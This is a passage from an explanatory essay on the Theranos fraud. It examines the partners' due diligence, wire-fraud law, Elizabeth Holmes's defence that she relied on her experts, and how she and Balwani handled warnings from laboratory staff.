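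Walgreens went ahead because it feared that its rival CVS would get there first, and its chief financial officer wanted to "move extremely fast". Becker's Hospital Review's *Where the Walgreens-Theranos partnership went wrong* reports that Walgreens' consultants had no access to the laboratories on a visit in 2011, when Theranos staff escorted the visitors even to the restrooms. Walgreens was reassured that Safeway was also making a deal. It did, however, postpone the launch that June until regulators were satisfied, even though it knew Theranos might go elsewhere.

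The 2012 agreement solved the regulatory problem by moving the testing out of the stores and into Theranos's own laboratory, which held a certificate under CLIA, the federal law on laboratories. Walgreens relied heavily on this certificate, but Hunter testified in the patients' lawsuit that CLIA inspectors "don't do anything to validate whether your tests are viable". Walgreens bought a $40 million loan note that could convert into shares, and promised a $100 million "innovation fee". The patients' lawyers say Walgreens did no further technical or financial checks before signing.

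That summer Theranos sent two Walgreens executives the results of its proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends a laboratory blind samples to measure. The reports listed conventional analyzers. One of the executives, a former manager at Quest Diagnostics, was satisfied. In October Walgreens hired another former Quest executive, Paul Rust, to spend a day reviewing the data. He saw a summary that did not identify the machines, and praised the "excellent performance". He later testified that he had been uncomfortable with the narrow assignment and had wanted to visit the laboratory and talk to the scientists.

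This is the strongest evidence against Walgreens, because the answer was in its own files, but it doesn't prove that anyone there understood it. A 2012 report showing conventional machines might have meant only that the new ones were not in use yet. When he sentenced Balwani, Judge Davila found that Walgreens didn't know other companies' machines ran the vast majority of tests. Nobody seems to have asked the obvious next question, which machine would run customers' samples, and in February 2013 the chief financial officer wrote, "We need a profit rocket now."

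Nurse practitioners in the stores kept asking about the tests after the launch. In mid-2014 their persistence led a chief medical officer to review four patients' results. He identified possible false positives and laboratory errors, and recommended a larger sample with venous comparisons at a traditional laboratory. Theranos showed him some of its own data instead, and by Walgreens' account he was satisfied. The patients' expert later said that this data showed the tests were unreliable. Although Walgreens had already heard from the nurses, an executive told *Wall Street Journal* reporters a year later, "trust me, if the results weren't there we would hear".

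The case never reached a jury. In May 2023 Judge David Campbell ruled that it must go to trial, but Walgreens settled within weeks, as Bloomberg Law's *Walgreens Settles Consumer Claims It Knew Theranos Was a Fraud* (2023) reported. Keller Rohrback, one of the patients' law firms, puts the settlement at $44 million. Customers received about double what they paid for their tests, and those who gave a tiny sample at Walgreens received about $1,000 more.

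### Safeway

Safeway signed with Theranos in 2010. Steve Burd, Safeway's chief executive at the time, testified that the company had first spent at least 100 hours investigating the technology, according to *What we've learned so far from the trial of Theranos' Elizabeth Holmes* (Mashayekhi, 2021). Safeway then spent more than $350 million, much of it on renovating nearly 1,000 stores for blood testing that never took place there.

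The time partners spent on due diligence is a poor measure of how well they checked the tests. Safeway and Walgreens both consulted researchers at leading medical institutions, and Holmes's defence used this to argue that the companies understood the risks. They would have learned more from an afternoon of running the same samples on a Theranos device and a conventional analyser than from meetings about Theranos's own data.

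### The people who looked and declined

Shane Weber, who reviewed the technology for Pfizer, found the answers to his technical questions "oblique, deflective, or evasive", in the words of the Ninth Circuit's opinion. He soon concluded that the tests had no "diagnostic or clinical interest to Pfizer".

Constance Cullen had a similar experience at Schering-Plough, another drug company. She worked with Theranos in 2009 on validating its methods and reached no conclusion, in part because Holmes was "cagey" at a due diligence meeting. That December Theranos sent her a report concluding that its own method was accurate and precise. Cullen testified that nobody at Schering-Plough had reached that view. Holmes later sent this report to Walgreens under Schering-Plough's logo.

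Not every investor who understood the field saw through Holmes. MedVenture's partners asked her a specialist's question and she walked out, but PFM, which also knew the field, invested. PFM was the only health-care specialist among the three 2014 investors named in the charges. Other specialist funds may have considered investing and declined, but Holmes was hand-picking families as investors by that autumn and may never have asked them.

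Besides their training, Weber and Cullen had the advantage that neither stood to lose a place in a deal. Pfizer wanted a tool for its own trials and could go on measuring blood as before if Theranos couldn't explain the device, so an evasive answer was enough to end the matter. To an investor who feared that another family would take the shares, the same evasiveness could look like a company protecting something valuable.

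### Why a careless victim is no defence

Some of these people were careless, but under US federal law that does not excuse Holmes. The wire fraud statute makes it a crime to use electronic communications, such as a bank transfer, to carry out a scheme to defraud. It punishes the scheme itself, so it applies even if the victim was careless or nobody was deceived.

The Supreme Court set this out in *Neder v. United States* in 1999. Prosecutors must prove that a falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision, but they need not prove that the victim was justified in relying on it. Requiring that proof would make it hardest to convict people who defraud the most trusting victims. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, applied the principle to mortgage lenders in *United States v. Lindsey*, holding that neither a lender's negligence nor its deliberate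 disregard of the information is a defence.

In a private lawsuit, by contrast, a person who sues for fraud usually has to show that relying on the lie was reasonable, so carelessness can lose them the case. Parloff, who had himself been too trusting, made the moral point in 2016 that "even the gullible aren't supposed to be lied to."

Wade could still use the investors' conduct in other ways. If an investor would have bought the shares regardless, the false statement may not have been material. An investor who had read the risk warnings might make a poor witness. And if Holmes thought investors understood that she was describing the future, she may not have meant to deceive them.

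The jury did not accept this view where the documents were clearest. It convicted Holmes over transfers from PFM, RDV and Mosley, although PFM had checked far more than the other two. It could not agree on the counts involving three investors from late 2013, including Lucas and Eisenman. The Idaho State Bar's *Elizabeth Holmes Theranos Founder CEO and Convicted Felon* (2022) attributes this to weaker evidence, because those investors had first invested before the most blatant lies and what Holmes told Lucas's firm about the military on a call in December 2013 was ambiguous. This explanation is a little generous to Holmes, given her recorded claim that month about work for special operations command.

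### Did the investors who asked more learn more?

Investors who asked questions did learn some true facts, but mostly from people other than Holmes and Balwani. PFM asked the two of them many questions and was told that the technology had no limits. It learned from a secret blood test and outside experts that Theranos drew blood from veins, that its results were slow, and that some tests did not work when miniaturized. Eisenman asked only Theranos, and after years of letters he knew little more than Mosley, who had just read the binder.

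However, better information didn't change the decision. PFM took each discovery to Balwani, who offered an explanation. When Walgreens raised its nurses' doubts with Theranos, the company supplied more data. Both relied on Theranos to resolve doubts about itself. Hunter's parallel tests would have provided a check that Theranos didn't control.

After the *Journal*'s articles appeared, PFM hired a private detective, who confirmed many of the details. Much of the truth was therefore available outside the company, although by then PFM knew what to ask and former employees may have been more willing to talk.

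The trial record also makes checking look less useful than it was. Prosecutors needed victims, so nearly every investor who testified had bought shares. Investors who asked more questions and decided not to invest had no loss to describe in court. Weber and Cullen testified only because Holmes had put their employers' logos on her reports.

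## Holmes's own account: she believed what her experts told her

Holmes said that she believed what her experts told her, whereas the explanations so far assume that she knew more than the people she persuaded. She gave this account under oath to the SEC in July 2017 and to the jury over seven days in November and December 2021. If it is true, her experts' assurances misled her before they misled anyone else, and Theranos's first problem was bad information inside the company.

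This account was also her legal defence. Prosecutors had to prove that she intended to defraud, and someone who honestly believes a false statement is not lying. But believing that everything will work out in the end is no defence. A founder who gives investors a revenue figure she knows is false has deceived them, even if she is sure next year's figure will be better.

### What the scientists told her

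The best evidence for Holmes comes from early 2010. Theranos was then using the Edison 3.0, which ran only immunoassays (tests that use antibodies to detect a substance). That February, her scientists described a new design, the 4.0, that would add three more methods on the same machine. She told the jury this mattered because "it meant that we could run any test," in testimony published as the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct (Continued)*.

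Holmes emailed Ian Gibbons, a biochemist and one of the company's most senior scientists, a list of the most common general chemistry tests and asked if the new system could run them. He replied on 22 February 2010 that "essentially all are possible". That email wasn't written for a jury, so it is much better evidence than her memory of what people said. She also testified that Robertson, her Stanford mentor, found the ideas very promising and the development plans feasible. His encouragement is less reliable because Theranos had been paying him as a consultant since 2009.

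But Gibbons was writing about a proposed machine. Holmes acknowledged at trial that the 4.0 still needed a lot of work on its assays, hardware and software, and that Theranos had to hire people to do it. She had told the SEC that she did not know how many tests it could run in 2010. No machine in that series ever tested a patient's sample. So the email supports her belief that Theranos could build a device to run almost any test, but investors in 2013 and 2014 heard that it already had one.

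Holmes told the SEC that by 2010 Theranos had validated tens of tests on the older device, "to what we understood validation to mean". Validation is the process of showing that a test is accurate. She said the company's understanding came from a guidance document it knew through its work for drug companies, and she thought the document drew on FDA guidelines. Theranos later learned, she said, that validation required something different. When the SEC's lawyer asked whether she had read the document herself, she answered, "I don't think so," and said that whoever was leading assay development would have read it.

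This fits her account that she left the science to scientists, as many chief executives have to. But in the same year she was telling Walgreens that drug companies had validated the technology, and she had not read the standard her own staff were using. George Shultz assumed the tests worked because he trusted Holmes. On this evidence, Holmes made a similar assumption because she trusted her staff, though she was far better placed than he was to check.

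Support from her directors could not fill that gap. Mattis, for example, knew about the technology mainly from Holmes, so any reassurance she took from his confidence rested largely on her own claims.

### Balwani's part

At trial, Holmes said that the laboratory directors oversaw the technology and that Balwani had closely controlled the finances. She told the SEC that in 2010 he was president and chief operating officer, and that she did not think the company had any other senior managers then.

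On her fourth day of testimony, Holmes described what she said was a decade of abuse by Balwani, who was about 20 years older than her. She said he told her that she didn't know what she was doing in business, that he was "astonished at my mediocrity", and that she would fail if she followed her instincts. According to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Holmes testifies that an abusive Balwani ordered her*, he insisted that she "become a new Elizabeth" under his direction. He gave her handwritten rules, including "I show no excitement." She also said, crying, that he had controlled what she ate and when she saw her family, and had forced her to have sex with him. *Elizabeth Holmes claims in court she was sexually abused* (Logan, 2021) reports that Balwani's lawyer, Jeffrey Coopersmith, who was in court that day, said his client denied the allegations.

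Holmes herself connected the relationship to the business. "He had taught me everything I thought I knew about business," she testified, and "I didn't question him in the way that I otherwise would have," according to Michigan Public's *Elizabeth Holmes spent 7 days defending herself against fraud* (2021). Axios' *Ex-Theranos CEO describes alleged abuse by former boyfriend and company exec* (2021) reports her saying that she began to question his expertise only after a critical CMS inspection report on the laboratory. She received the report in January 2016, more than a year after the last of the investments for which the jury convicted her.

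By Holmes's account, while statesmen and magazines were praising her, the person closest to her was telling her that her judgement was worthless, and she followed his. If that is accurate, flattery is the wrong explanation for at least part of what happened. Her account gets some support from a text in which, according to Bloomberg, he told her, "I have molded you."

Robert Leach, the lead prosecutor, answered by having Holmes read other, affectionate texts aloud. He told the court that the couple had used the word "love" at least 594 times in more than 12,000 messages. This proves little, because people in abusive relationships often send loving messages. Leach's better argument was that the abuse could explain only so much. Barbara McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, told NPR that jurors could find the testimony "to be true but not exonerating".

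The abuse could explain why Holmes accepted Balwani's financial model without challenging it. It explains much less of what she did without him, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that Leach took particular care to separate Balwani from the two most damaging allegations, the drug companies' logos and the claims about the military. After Holmes finished testifying, the prosecutors asked the judge to strike the abuse allegations from the record as irrelevant. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Exhibit Admissibility Proceedings and Rule 29 Motion* shows that the judge asked for written arguments and put off deciding.

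### The prosecution's answer

Leach tried to show that Holmes had the power to find out the truth and already knew much of it. She owned most of the company and could have dismissed Balwani or the whole board. Balwani had not kept secrets from her about the laboratory, according to techyes' *Elizabeth holmes theranos fraud trial cross examination* (2021). Holmes agreed that all roads led to her as chief executive. When her own lawyer questioned her again, she said she had felt that the buck stopped with her but had not been aware of every decision, as Cohen (2021) reported in *Elizabeth Holmes rests her case after testifying for 7 days*. No chief executive is aware of every decision, so the argument had to depend on what she did know.

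The New York Times' *Prosecutors Push Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos to Take Responsibility* describes more than five hours in which Leach went through texts, notes and emails showing Holmes and Balwani discussing problems with the technology and the business. She had also received complaints from staff. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, the judge admitted one employee's email to Holmes only to show that she had notice of the problems it described, not that they existed. Likewise, encouraging emails from her scientists can show what Holmes had reason to believe, but not that the device worked.

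She was involved in small details, too. The SEC's list of exhibits to her 2017 testimony includes an email she sent on 13 August 2013, copied to Balwani, with the subject line "Re devices in the demo room for tomorrow's meeting". She sent it a few weeks before the Walgreens launch, during the period when, the SEC alleged, she had staff arrange equipment to impress Walgreens executives. The subject line suggests that she didn't leave the demonstrations to other people, though it doesn't prove that she staged anything.

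Holmes's explanation for not telling investors or Walgreens about the commercial analyzers hurt her case more than the emails did, because in giving it she conceded that she knew about the analyzers. She said she considered Theranos's modifications to the machines a trade secret, which "big medical device companies like Siemens" could easily copy if word got out, because they had more engineers and more money. She said she had told the board, the FDA and CMS, which could protect the secret. Leach pointed out that Mattis, a director, had testified that he did not know.

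Holmes had a reasonable point about the modifications, which a competitor might well have copied. But she could have kept the engineering secret and still told investors that most tests ran on other companies' machines. Investors can also sign confidentiality agreements. She conceded to Leach that telling investors Theranos did not use such machines would have been wrong.

On other points she did not rely on good faith at all. Godoy (2021), in *Elizabeth Holmes denies misleading investors in trial testimony*, reported that she denied ever telling investors that the military was using the technology in the field, and said that such statements would not have been true. She also said she did not recall giving an investor a revenue forecast of $990 million. Her explanations therefore depended on quite different things:

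| What investors heard or read | Her explanation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos could run nearly any blood test | Her scientists told her so | Her belief in the technology |
| Drug companies had validated the device, in reports with their logos | She thought the companies backed the technology, and wished she had handled it differently | Her belief about the companies, which doesn't explain adding logos without permission |
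| Nothing about other companies' machines | The modifications were a trade secret | Her need for secrecy, since she knew the facts |
| Soldiers were using the device in the field | She never said so | Several investors having misremembered |
| Revenue would reach about $1 billion in 2015 | Balwani's model produced the forecasts | Her trust in Balwani |

Only the first explanation depends on whether she believed the technology worked.

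Her lawyers argued in the *Reply Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes* (Cline, Downey and colleagues, 2023) that every allegation "rose and fell on whether Holmes believed the technology worked". They wrote that prosecutors had made her claims about the technology the "thread" of the investor case in their closing argument, but lacked the data for a reliable scientific analysis and dropped the expert they had hired. They also objected that a 2016 CMS report does not show what she believed when investors paid. This is a good objection, because someone who learns in January 2016 that her laboratory is dangerous may have honestly thought it safe in 2014.

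The appeal judges did not accept that the case depended entirely on the technology. In a passage quoted by Law & Crime, they wrote that false claims about the device were "only one of numerous types of misrepresentations" that prosecutors had set out to prove.

### Believing the claim and faking the evidence

A police officer who is certain that a suspect is guilty may plant a weapon in the suspect's car. The officer sincerely believes the conclusion but knows that the evidence for it is false. His belief is part of his motive, because he thinks the false evidence will lead the jury to the right verdict. A founder can likewise sincerely believe that a product works while knowing that the evidence presented for it is false.

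Suppose a founder honestly thinks there is a 65% chance that her device works, while an investor who knows how hard the problem is puts the chance at 10%. A drug company's laboratory would approve 90% of working devices and 5% of useless ones. Reading that the laboratory approved the device would raise the investor's estimate from 10% to about 67%. Learning that the laboratory rejected it would instead lower the estimate to about 1%.

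If the founder forges an approval, the investor ends up almost exactly as confident as she is. She has hidden the fact that would have sent the investor away and replaced the laboratory's judgement with her own, though she may feel that she has misled nobody about anything important. The investor paid attention to the report because it seemed to come from someone else.

Holmes's account is a plausible explanation of the reports she sent to Walgreens and later to investors. She said she added the drug companies' logos because she thought the companies had backed the technology. Her lawyer, Kevin Downey, called the matter a "sideshow" and pointed out that two of the three altered reports had also gone directly to the drug companies. That suggests she was not trying to hide the documents from them. But the drug companies' staff didn't know that Walgreens took the reports to be their work, so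 they could not object.

Holmes's remarks about the future fit the same pattern. She testified that she had meant to describe what Theranos could achieve over the next one, five or ten years, and that investors "weren't interested in today, or tomorrow or next month". This was not true of every investor, since PFM had asked about the technology's limits and was told there were none. A founder who expects next year's device to remove the limits may find it easy to say there are none, but that answer is still false about the current device.

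On her last day of testimony, Holmes was asked whether she had ever tried to mislead investors. She replied, "Never", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *In final day of testimony, Holmes rejects claims she misled anyone* (2021). Downey also asked whether she had led patients to believe that Theranos could offer accurate tests while knowing it could not, and she said, "Of course not."

### What the split verdict says about her beliefs

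The jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of wire fraud over three transfers in 2014, which meant finding that she had intended to deceive investors about something that mattered. The jurors did not have to find that she thought the device was useless. They could have relied on the revenue figures, the logos and the military claims while accepting that she believed in the device.

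The acquittals on the patient charges are consistent with Holmes believing that the tests were accurate. They are equally consistent with jurors suspecting that she knew better but thinking the evidence tied Balwani to the patients more closely than it tied her. An acquittal means only that the prosecutors left a reasonable doubt, and the jurors did not have to explain it. The jury's failure to agree on the three investments from 2013 is even weaker evidence of what she believed, since it shows only that at least one juror disagreed with the rest.

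So the verdict rules out the simplest version of her account, in which she honestly believed everything she told investors, but her scientists' optimism may still have misled her about what the technology could become.

### Her case since the conviction

Holmes has not adopted that middle position. In a prison interview with People in February 2025, she said she had refused to plead guilty to crimes she did not commit. "Theranos failed. But failure is not fraud," she said. She also said she first had to accept that her relationship with Balwani had happened, and then forgive herself "for my own part".

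The slogan is correct but does not answer the charges, which concerned what she told investors while the company was raising money. Pfizer did not write the report that carried its logo, and that would be true even if the device had eventually worked.

The Ninth Circuit rejected her appeal that same month and later refused to rehear it. No judge on the court asked for a vote on a hearing before a larger panel, according to ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition*. In September 2026, a message on her X account said she had been "silenced for a long time" before her imprisonment and was "fighting to prove my innocence". She had by then spent 1,216 days in prison, according to TMZ's *Elizabeth Holmes Says She's Fighting to Prove Her Innocence* (2026).

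The documentary released that October gave her account its largest audience in years, and sent some viewers back to the trial. Bower (2026), in *You Can See Everything Elizabeth Holmes Said Under Oath*, wrote that she left the cinema wanting to revisit the evidence, and posted links to the trial transcripts and to Holmes's SEC testimony. The legal news service Law360 also published a fact-check of the film, under the headline *'Why Would I Deceive You?'*

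## What happened to warnings from inside the laboratory

Many of the people running the tests spoke up about their doubts. Some of their warnings never reached Holmes, while others reached her but still failed. Her account depends partly on what her experts didn't tell her, since she might have believed the encouraging emails in good faith if they had kept their doubts to themselves.

McGinn (2022), in *Startup Ethics*, examined ten scientists, engineers and designers who tried to prevent harm at Theranos. Eight took their concerns to someone with the power to act, eight resigned, and four later gave information to Carreyrou or a regulator. McGinn, an ethicist in Stanford's engineering school, relied heavily on Carreyrou's book and looked only for responsible conduct. His study is good evidence of how Theranos treated people who complained, but it doesn't show how many kept quiet.

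### Ian Gibbons and the other early critics

Ian Gibbons, a biochemist who led or co-led the chemistry group from 2005 to 2010, told Holmes in February 2010 that "essentially all" the common chemistry tests were possible on a future machine, but he had a lower opinion of the machines Theranos already had. According to McGinn, Gibbons's data suggested that the tests he and his colleagues designed were rarely as accurate inside the company's devices as on the laboratory bench. He argued with the engineer in charge of the Edison and opposed accepting a lower standard of accuracy for the device, whose results patients would receive.

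That argument may never have reached Holmes, but another complaint did, according to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*. In 2010 Gibbons told Channing Robertson, Holmes's Stanford mentor, that he was worried about the company. Robertson told Holmes, who fired Gibbons and then took him back in a lesser role after colleagues objected. Robertson was better placed than almost anyone to persuade her to listen to her senior chemist.

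Gibbons took his own life in May 2013, when he was due to give evidence in a patent lawsuit that Theranos had brought. Abadal and Potts (2022), in *A MacIntyrean account of chronic moral injury*, write that he suffered "chronic moral injury", the damage that builds up when someone who wants to do good work has to do it in a corrupt or badly run organization, and that this ultimately led to his death. His conflict with the company was real, but this kind of account cannot establish the cause of a suicide.

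Gibbons's 2010 email gives some support to one of the four explanations, Holmes's own. But if Carreyrou is right, Holmes also knew that Gibbons was unhappy with how the company was run, and she punished him for it.

McGinn tells of several less famous critics who got much the same treatment:

| Who | The concern | Whom they told | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Arriola, head of design | Terminally ill cancer patients were using an unreliable early device at home in a pilot study for Pfizer | Holmes | Holmes said drug companies wanted the system and told her to consider whether Theranos was the right place for her. Arriola resigned. |
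| Aaron Moore, engineer | Older patients could not be expected to work the device properly at home | Holmes and his own boss | His boss suggested he find a smaller pond. He left in June 2008. |
| Diana Dupuy, laboratory scientist | A badly trained colleague was making results unreliable | The laboratory head and Balwani | Nobody acted on her emails. Balwani fired her, ostensibly for raising unpaid supplier bills. |
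| Mark Pandori, laboratory co-director | Holmes might exaggerate the tests to the press | Balwani | Balwani refused to let the laboratory directors check her claims first. Pandori resigned the same day. |

Arriola and Moore complained years before George Shultz joined the board, when Holmes had few eminent supporters, so fame can't explain why she ignored them. Pandori, by contrast, resigned in the spring of 2014, around the time Roger Parloff was researching his *Fortune* profile of Holmes. If Balwani had agreed to Pandori's request that two qualified people check what Holmes told journalists, they could have corrected it before it made her famous.

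### Two warnings before the launch

Theranos planned to start testing Walgreens customers on 9 September 2013. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed its assay systems, knew that some of the Edison's tests were unreliable. She told Holmes so in several meetings and urged her to wait. She testified that the newest Edisons had still had problems in the previous few days. By her account, quoted in Courthouse News, Holmes replied that she "had promised to deliver to the customers" and didn't have much of a choice. Gangakhedkar resigned, and the launch went ahead.

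Gangakhedkar said Holmes had pressed her to validate tests that plainly weren't working. Holmes denied putting pressure on laboratory staff. Gangakhedkar's account is some of the most direct evidence that Holmes knew about the Edison's faults, and the reason Holmes reportedly gave for going ahead was commercial. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive records that Gangakhedkar testified with immunity from prosecution, after her lawyer indicated she would otherwise invoke her right not to incriminate herself. She therefore had a reason to stress the pressure from above, though immunity would not have protected her if she lied on the stand.

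Lance Wade, Holmes's lawyer, pointed out that Gangakhedkar worked in research and development, not in the clinical laboratory that tested patients. Gangakhedkar said she wasn't aware of any completed validation of the Edison 3.0 when she left. Her colleagues could have finished it afterward, but they had very little time.

In August, Adam Rosendorff, the director of the clinical laboratory, emailed Holmes that the device was not ready. MassDevice's *Former Theranos lab director takes the stand* reported that he also raised concerns about staffing and training. He wanted a few more weeks. On 31 August, nine days before the launch, Holmes asked how many tests had completed validation, and a scientist replied that none had. ABC 17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story* reported that Rosendorff, questioned by Wade, clarified that this was a "soft launch" for friends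 and family. That limited the number of patients at risk but did not reduce the risk to each patient.

Rosendorff also went to Holmes in person because he thought it would "have more impact" than going to Balwani, who frequently dismissed his concerns, NBC Washington reported. A countdown to the launch hung on her office window. He described accuracy problems with three tests, and testified that she trembled and her voice broke. "She didn't seem surprised to me," he said. She told him Theranos could use conventional laboratory equipment where necessary.

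Most of the warnings changed nothing, but after an expert told Holmes that the Edison wasn't ready, Theranos used other companies' analyzers. These were usually safer for patients than the Edison, at least where Theranos had not modified them. Holmes still didn't delay the launch, and she hid the commercial analyzers from investors while telling them the same story as before. Her answer to the expert suggests that she believed him, which favours deception over her own account.

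### A director who saw less than his chief executive

Rosendorff said he continued to have "frequent conversations with Elizabeth" about his concerns after the launch, as Dark Daily reported. Meanwhile, colleagues sent some emails about worrying test results to Holmes and Balwani but not to him. McGinn adds that the company stopped showing him quality-control data while he was still responsible for the laboratory's work. If so, Holmes, who said she had relied on her experts, was at times better informed about bad results than the expert in charge.

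Doctors rang to question odd results, and Rosendorff testified that managers often expected him to find explanations other than the test. Late in 2014 Holmes's brother, who worked at Theranos, asked him to reassure another sceptical doctor. He refused and resigned. He had been saving copies of his emails with Holmes and Balwani to a personal account, and he later shared some of his correspondence about the laboratory with Carreyrou.

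According to O'Brien's *Former lab director testified Theranos prioritized PR and funding over patient care*, Holmes's lawyers argued that the people running the laboratory were responsible for the accuracy of the tests. Wade cross-examined Rosendorff for days on this point. RWC Pulse lists his duties as laboratory director as validating tests before anyone used them on patients, withdrawing tests that seemed wrong, answering complaints and keeping the laboratory within federal law. *Elizabeth Holmes' defense strikes back in cross-examination of lab director* (2021) reports that Rosendorff admitted approving the company's unofficial practice of discarding outliers, readings that looked too far from the rest.

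These points count against Rosendorff. He had the authority to stop a doubtful test, and patients could fairly ask why he didn't use it more often or resign sooner. But a director can't withdraw a test because of data he never sees. His failings also don't show that Holmes didn't know about the problems, since he says he told her.

He seems to have had mixed feelings afterwards. In August 2022, months after the verdict, he went uninvited to Holmes's home to speak to her, and Judge Davila postponed the sentencing to question him under oath. Liedtke (2022), in *Prosecution witness stands by testimony in Holmes trial*, reports that he stood by his testimony.

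### Erika Cheung and the deleted readings

Erika Cheung turned down other job offers to join Theranos because she was dazzled by Holmes, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company’s blood tests*. She still noticed problems within weeks.

In November 2013 Cheung ran a quality-control check on an Edison before testing a patient's vitamin D. The machine failed twice. She asked what to do, and a colleague from research and development deleted two readings as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out a result. Cheung testified that staff often removed two of the six readings used to produce a result. She said Theranos had no written definition of an outlier and had assigned nobody to decide what counted as one.

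A made-up example shows why the missing rule matters. Suppose the control sample contains 100 units, the laboratory accepts an average between 90 and 110, and the six readings are 97, 101, 104, 108, 127 and 135. They average 112, so the machine fails. Without the two highest readings, the average is 102.5 and it passes. Dropping a reading can be proper, for instance if an air bubble spoiled it, as long as the laboratory set the rule beforehand. If staff choose which readings to drop after seeing the average, they can make a poor machine pass. The patient's sample then goes through the same machine, and because nobody knows its true value, nobody can tell which readings are the stray ones.

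KEYT reported that Wade showed the jury calibration tables in which Theranos had recorded its removal of data. The tables are evidence that staff weren't hiding the deletions, but they don't answer Cheung's complaint, because recording a deletion doesn't show that there was a good reason for it.

About one in four Edison checks failed overall, but Cheung put the rate at 50% for thyroid markers and testosterone, and she told the jury that patients "had the same chance as flipping a coin" of getting their results, according to Courthouse News. If she meant correct results, the comparison goes too far, because a machine that fails half its checks does not necessarily give wrong answers half the time. The failures did cause long delays. She described colleagues sleeping in their cars because they had to run samples over and over.

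She then refused to run a hepatitis C test on the Edison, because the chemicals had expired and the machines were overdue for recalibration. She spoke to the laboratory's co-director and used a commercial kit instead. Balwani was angry when he found out. In April 2014 she took her concerns to him directly. He questioned her qualifications, told her to process samples and leave the problems to others, and said she needed to tell him "whether you want to work here or not". She resigned that month and later reported the laboratory to federal regulators.

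The defence had several answers to her:

- She was a recent graduate in her first job, and her superiors had doctorates and medical degrees.
- She mostly ran experiments and compiled data for other people to analyse, and she did not know several of the regulatory standards and company policies that applied.
- Theranos was trying to fix its errors, and Wade produced a 2014 document on improving quality control that she had never seen.
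- Few patients were involved. Wade suggested about 10 patient samples in November 2013 and 17 that December, and she could not remember.

Her inexperience limits what she could say about the company as a whole. It casts much less doubt on her account of seeing a colleague delete two readings and send out a result, since noticing that takes no doctorate. The small numbers are a fair objection for the first months, but Theranos eventually voided 50,000 to 60,000 tests.

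Cheung's case is more favorable to Holmes than the others are. Cheung had spoken to Holmes for about an hour, at her job interview, and never took the complaint to her, so this warning stopped with Balwani. Cheung went no further because she thought Tyler Shultz was already telling Holmes.

### Tyler Shultz, Holmes and his grandfather

Tyler Shultz joined Theranos in 2013, just after finishing a biology degree at Stanford, and helped validate tests on the Edison, the company's blood-testing device. In an experiment on syphilis, the device detected 65% of the positive samples in one run and 80% in another, but the company's validation report gave the figure as 95%. Counting a sample as detected if either run caught it would bring the rate to about 93%, provided the misses in the two runs were unrelated (35% of 20% is 7%). But an ordinary patient is tested once, and at the first run's rate,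 35 out of every 100 people with syphilis would have tested negative.

He asked to see Holmes, who met him and suggested he talk to Daniel Young, a vice president. According to McGinn, Young eventually acknowledged that "sometimes Elizabeth exaggerates in an interview setting". The public and many investors knew Theranos through those interviews, but nobody was telling them what Young had conceded to a junior employee.

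Tyler also complained about proficiency testing (PT), in which a laboratory is supposed to run blind samples on the equipment it uses for patients. Theranos ran some of the samples on both the Edison and commercial analyzers and got substantially different results, especially for vitamin D. It reported only the commercial results, even though it often used the Edison for patients. Tyler used a pseudonym to describe the practice, without naming the company, to an official at the New York State health department, who replied that it was "a form of PT cheating".

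Tyler then wrote to Holmes again, in five dense paragraphs. Balwani replied with a severe reprimand, and Tyler resigned. Holmes had received a written warning with data attached and had left the reply to Balwani, whom it partly concerned. That is hard to reconcile with her account of trusting her scientists, unless she thought only the senior ones counted.

Unlike anyone else in the laboratory, Tyler could also take his concerns to his grandfather, George Shultz. He and Cheung had dinner at Shultz's home and told him about problems with the hardware, the software and the quality control. BNN Bloomberg (2021) quotes Cheung's summary of what she told him: "What they're telling you is not actually what's going on internally." Shultz was not persuaded. Tyler has since recalled him saying that the company couldn't convince him Tyler was stupid, but had convinced him Tyler was wrong.

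This is the clearest case in the record of status outweighing evidence. Shultz had two witnesses who worked with the machine and could describe particular tests, but he also had the word of a founder he had met every week for almost three years and who, according to Tyler, had lied to him about what the technology could do. Deception explains what he believed before the dinner, but not why he failed to check afterwards, when a director could have asked for the quality-control records of one test and shown them to an outside pathologist. In 2017 he testified that it had not occurred to him to probe whether Theranos used its own technology, though it should have after that dinner.

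George Shultz's initial scepticism was understandable, because new graduates do misunderstand what they see, and Balwani was saying that Tyler had. But anybody with access could have tested Tyler's claim, and Shultz instead settled it by deciding whom to trust.

### Kingshuk Das's finding

By the time Kingshuk Das became laboratory director, the press and regulators were already examining the company. Dark Daily reports that when he was hired, nobody told him federal inspectors had found the laboratory deficient.

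Das reported directly to Holmes and repeatedly warned her about the Edison. He once told her that the machine had reported prostate-specific antigen, a protein made by the prostate, in female patients, who should have almost none. Holmes suggested that a rare breast cancer could explain it, which he found "implausible" (Seamons, 2021, *Theranos Lab Chief Brought Issue to Holmes, Got 'Implausible' Reply*). A rare cancer might explain one such result but is a poor explanation for several.

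He concluded that the machines "were not performing from the very beginning" and decided to void all the patient tests that Theranos had run on them in 2014 and 2015. Holmes blamed quality control instead of the machines, according to Thomas's summary of press reports on the testimony. The difference mattered to her because, if staff had merely run the checks badly, the Edison might still have been a good device and her claims about it might have been roughly true.

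In cross-examination, Wade focused on the laboratory's reforms and Holmes's support for the review, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Kingshuk Das*. Holmes hired a qualified director and Theranos voided the results, but the trial judge found that the voiding was not voluntary. The Ninth Circuit saw no clear error in that finding, in the opinion that Balwani's lawyers reprinted for the U.S. Supreme Court (2026).

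In this case, a laboratory scientist's warning led to a decision that protected patients, though regulators had to force it. The episode came too late to show what Holmes believed when she sold shares in 2014, but it does show how she treated an expert whose conclusion she disliked. That weakens her claim that she simply relied on what experts told her.

### Why most warnings went no further

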